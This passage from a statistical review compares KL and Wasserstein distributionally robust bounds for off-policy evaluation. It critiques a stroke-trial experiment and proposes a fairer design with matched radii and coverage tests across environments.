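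The outlier is therefore a context that never occurs in the new environment, so the weight that the KL worst case puts on it is wasted. Shen and colleagues recommend Wasserstein sets when the data contain outliers with high costs. This is good advice if the outliers are recording errors or patients whom the new hospital will not admit. If the new hospital will admit such patients, the analyst may need a bound that rises with their cost.

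Wasserstein sets can also exaggerate rare events. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* gives an example from electricity planning, where demand is usually 1, 1.5 or 2 units but reaches 4 with a probability of 1%. At an unsquared Wasserstein radius of 0.15, the worst case moves 7.5% of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4, which raises the extreme event's probability from 1% to 8.5%. Adding a KL term with a weight of 97% lowers that worst-case probability to 4.8%.

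That improvement also depends on the radius. The worst case with the KL term has a combined distance of only about 0.04 from the nominal distribution. A plain KL set with a radius of 0.15 would raise the probability of the extreme event to about 10%, more than the Wasserstein set does.

### The International Stroke Trial

Shen and colleagues' main experiment uses the stroke data, with the context shift they created by removing half of the training patients who were not fully conscious. The context consisted of age, sex, level of consciousness, blood pressure, stroke subtype, atrial fibrillation, and whether the patient noticed the symptoms on waking. All the KL and Wasserstein methods used the same two decision trees to predict costs, with settings chosen by cross-validation.

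They evaluated a policy that flips a coin to give either both aspirin and heparin or neither. The trial had assigned these actions with equal probability, so the average cost in the test set estimates the policy's true cost without reweighting. That average was 0.38, compared with 0.28 in the reduced training set. The table shows the bounds for the coin flip and for the policies learned at each radius.

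| Set and method | Radius | Bound, coin flip | Bound, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, separate sets | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| KL, separate sets | 0.1 | 0.374 | 0.368 |
| KL, separate sets | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein, linear program | 0.03 | 0.53 | – |
| Wasserstein, linear program | 0.05 | 0.61 | – |
| Wasserstein, linear program | 0.1 | 0.79 | – |
| Wasserstein, stochastic gradient | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
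| Wasserstein, stochastic gradient | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Wasserstein, stochastic gradient | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

All six Wasserstein bounds for the coin flip are above the true cost, while the KL bounds at radii of 0.01 and 0.1 are below it. The linear program gives lower values than the stochastic gradient method partly because it moves patients only to contexts observed in the training set. The stochastic gradient results may be above or below the exact values, because smoothing lowers the bound and an imprecise $\lambda$ raises it.

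The learned policy has two parameters, the probability of treating a fully conscious patient and the probability of treating any other patient. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.03, the policy assigned treatment to every fully conscious patient and 80% of the others. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that early treatment is effective in the whole population. But the policy comes from fitted trees, and they report no confidence interval for the treatment effect.

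They also do not report the learned policies' cost in the test set. The lower bounds in the last column show that each learned policy beats the coin flip on the objective the method minimised, but not that it would beat an ordinary policy in the new environment. Because the trial randomised treatment, importance weighting could have estimated the test cost of both policies.

### Problems with the stroke comparison

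The failures at the two smaller KL radii do not show that KL sets are worse, because the KL and Wasserstein radii are not matched. At a radius of 1.0, the KL bound of 0.74 is valid and lower than three of the six Wasserstein bounds. The KL bound rises continuously with the radius, so a radius somewhat above 0.1 would have given a valid bound below 0.53, the lowest Wasserstein bound.

The valid bounds are also loose. The lowest Wasserstein bound is 39% above the true cost, and the highest is 176% above it. A bound of 9, the highest possible cost, would also be valid, so a comparison has to consider how high the bounds are as well as whether they hold.

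A more serious problem is that the experiment does not test the main theoretical objection to KL sets, that they exclude environments with new contexts. Removing half of a group makes its contexts rarer in the training population but does not eliminate them. Let $s$ be the share of test patients who are not fully conscious. Relative to the training population, these patients are $2-s$ times as common in the test population, and fully conscious patients are $1-s/2$ times as common. The KL divergence of the test population from the training population is therefore

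$$s\log(2-s)+(1-s)\log(1-s/2)=\log(1-s/2)+s\log 2.$$

This is at most 0.060 for any $s$, and 0.040 if a quarter of test patients are not fully conscious. A KL set of radius 0.1 centred on the training population therefore contains the test population, so its exact bound cannot be below the true test cost. The reported bound of 0.374 is too low because of errors in the estimates.

The KL bound falls short by only 0.006, which chance alone could explain. Costs are whole numbers with an average of 0.38, so their standard deviation is at least 0.49. With 5,000 test patients, the standard error of the average would be at least 0.007.

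The outcome model may also have contributed. Suppose that a quarter of test patients are not fully conscious and that the removal caused the entire rise from 0.28 to 0.38. Changing only the proportions of the two groups would then give KL bounds of at least 0.33 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.44 at a radius of 0.1. The reported bounds are lower, at 0.30 and 0.374, so either the trees understated the difference in cost between the groups or part of the rise was due to chance.

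It is also unclear whether the Wasserstein sets contain the test population, because Shen and colleagues do not report how they scaled the consciousness variable. If a quarter of test patients are not fully conscious, the removal reduced their share of the training population to one in seven. Reversing the removal requires moving about 10.7% of patients to a lower level of consciousness. If each level counts as at least one unit of distance, the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.107, which is more than all three radii. The bounds would then have had no guarantee, and would have held because the worst case concentrated a smaller shift on patients whose costs rose most.

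### A fairer comparison

A fairer experiment would match the radii and test the bounds on many shifts. One way to match the radii is to set each to the exact distance between the training and test distributions, as in the outlier example. This shows how loose each bound is when the analyst knows the size of the shift. In practice the analyst does not know it, so the experiment should also choose radii using one group of environments and test the bounds on others.

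The Michigan data would suit such an experiment. The analyst could omit one city at a time, find the smallest KL and Wasserstein radii at which the bounds hold in 90 of the other 100, and check whether each bound holds in the omitted city. Repeating this for all 101 cities would estimate coverage, the share of cities where the bound holds, with a standard error of about three percentage points if true coverage is 90%. If both methods reach the desired coverage, the one with the lower average bound is more useful. Small cities would need special care because noise in their estimated costs can make a good bound seem to fail.

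Two 2026 papers from other fields include parts of this design. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* uses bootstrap resampling to give its combined set the same confidence level as a plain Wasserstein set, which matches the two sets for sampling noise but not for a change of environment. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* counts how often its set contains the true distribution in 1,000 simulated samples. It chooses one of its radii from the same samples, so that radius has about 90% coverage by construction. Neither paper compares KL and Wasserstein sets for off-policy evaluation.

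The test should also include several types of shift, because the type can determine which set does better. Suppose 5% of patients in the risk-score example move from score 0 to score 2, so the three scores have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The true cost is then 1.30. The exact KL radius is 0.0084, which gives a bound of 1.301. The exact Wasserstein radius is 0.1, which gives a bound of 1.6. The KL bound is very close to the true cost because the shift closely resembles the reweighting in the KL set's worst case. If some of those patients moved to score 3 instead, no KL radius would be large enough to include the new distribution.

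In a simulation, Blanchet and colleagues trained an ordinary policy and a robust policy with a KL radius of 0.2 on 2,500 records. They then drew 100 shifted datasets at a fixed KL divergence from the original distribution, the test radius, and recorded each policy's highest average cost. They repeated this 1,000 times at each of six test radii from 0.02 to 0.4. The robust policy did better than the ordinary one at every test radius, by 0.001 to 0.0024, on costs of around −0.24. This suggests that the training radius does not have to match the actual shift. But every test shift had a finite KL divergence, so the simulation did not test new contexts. It also did not include a Wasserstein method.

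Experiments on learned policies should compare their actual costs in the test environments with those of an ordinary policy. Wang, Chen and Wang cite empirical studies in which an overly conservative set worsened performance enough to offset the benefit of protection against context shifts. Reporting only worst-case values would hide this problem, because the ordinary policy will usually have a higher worst-case value even when its cost is lower in every environment tested.
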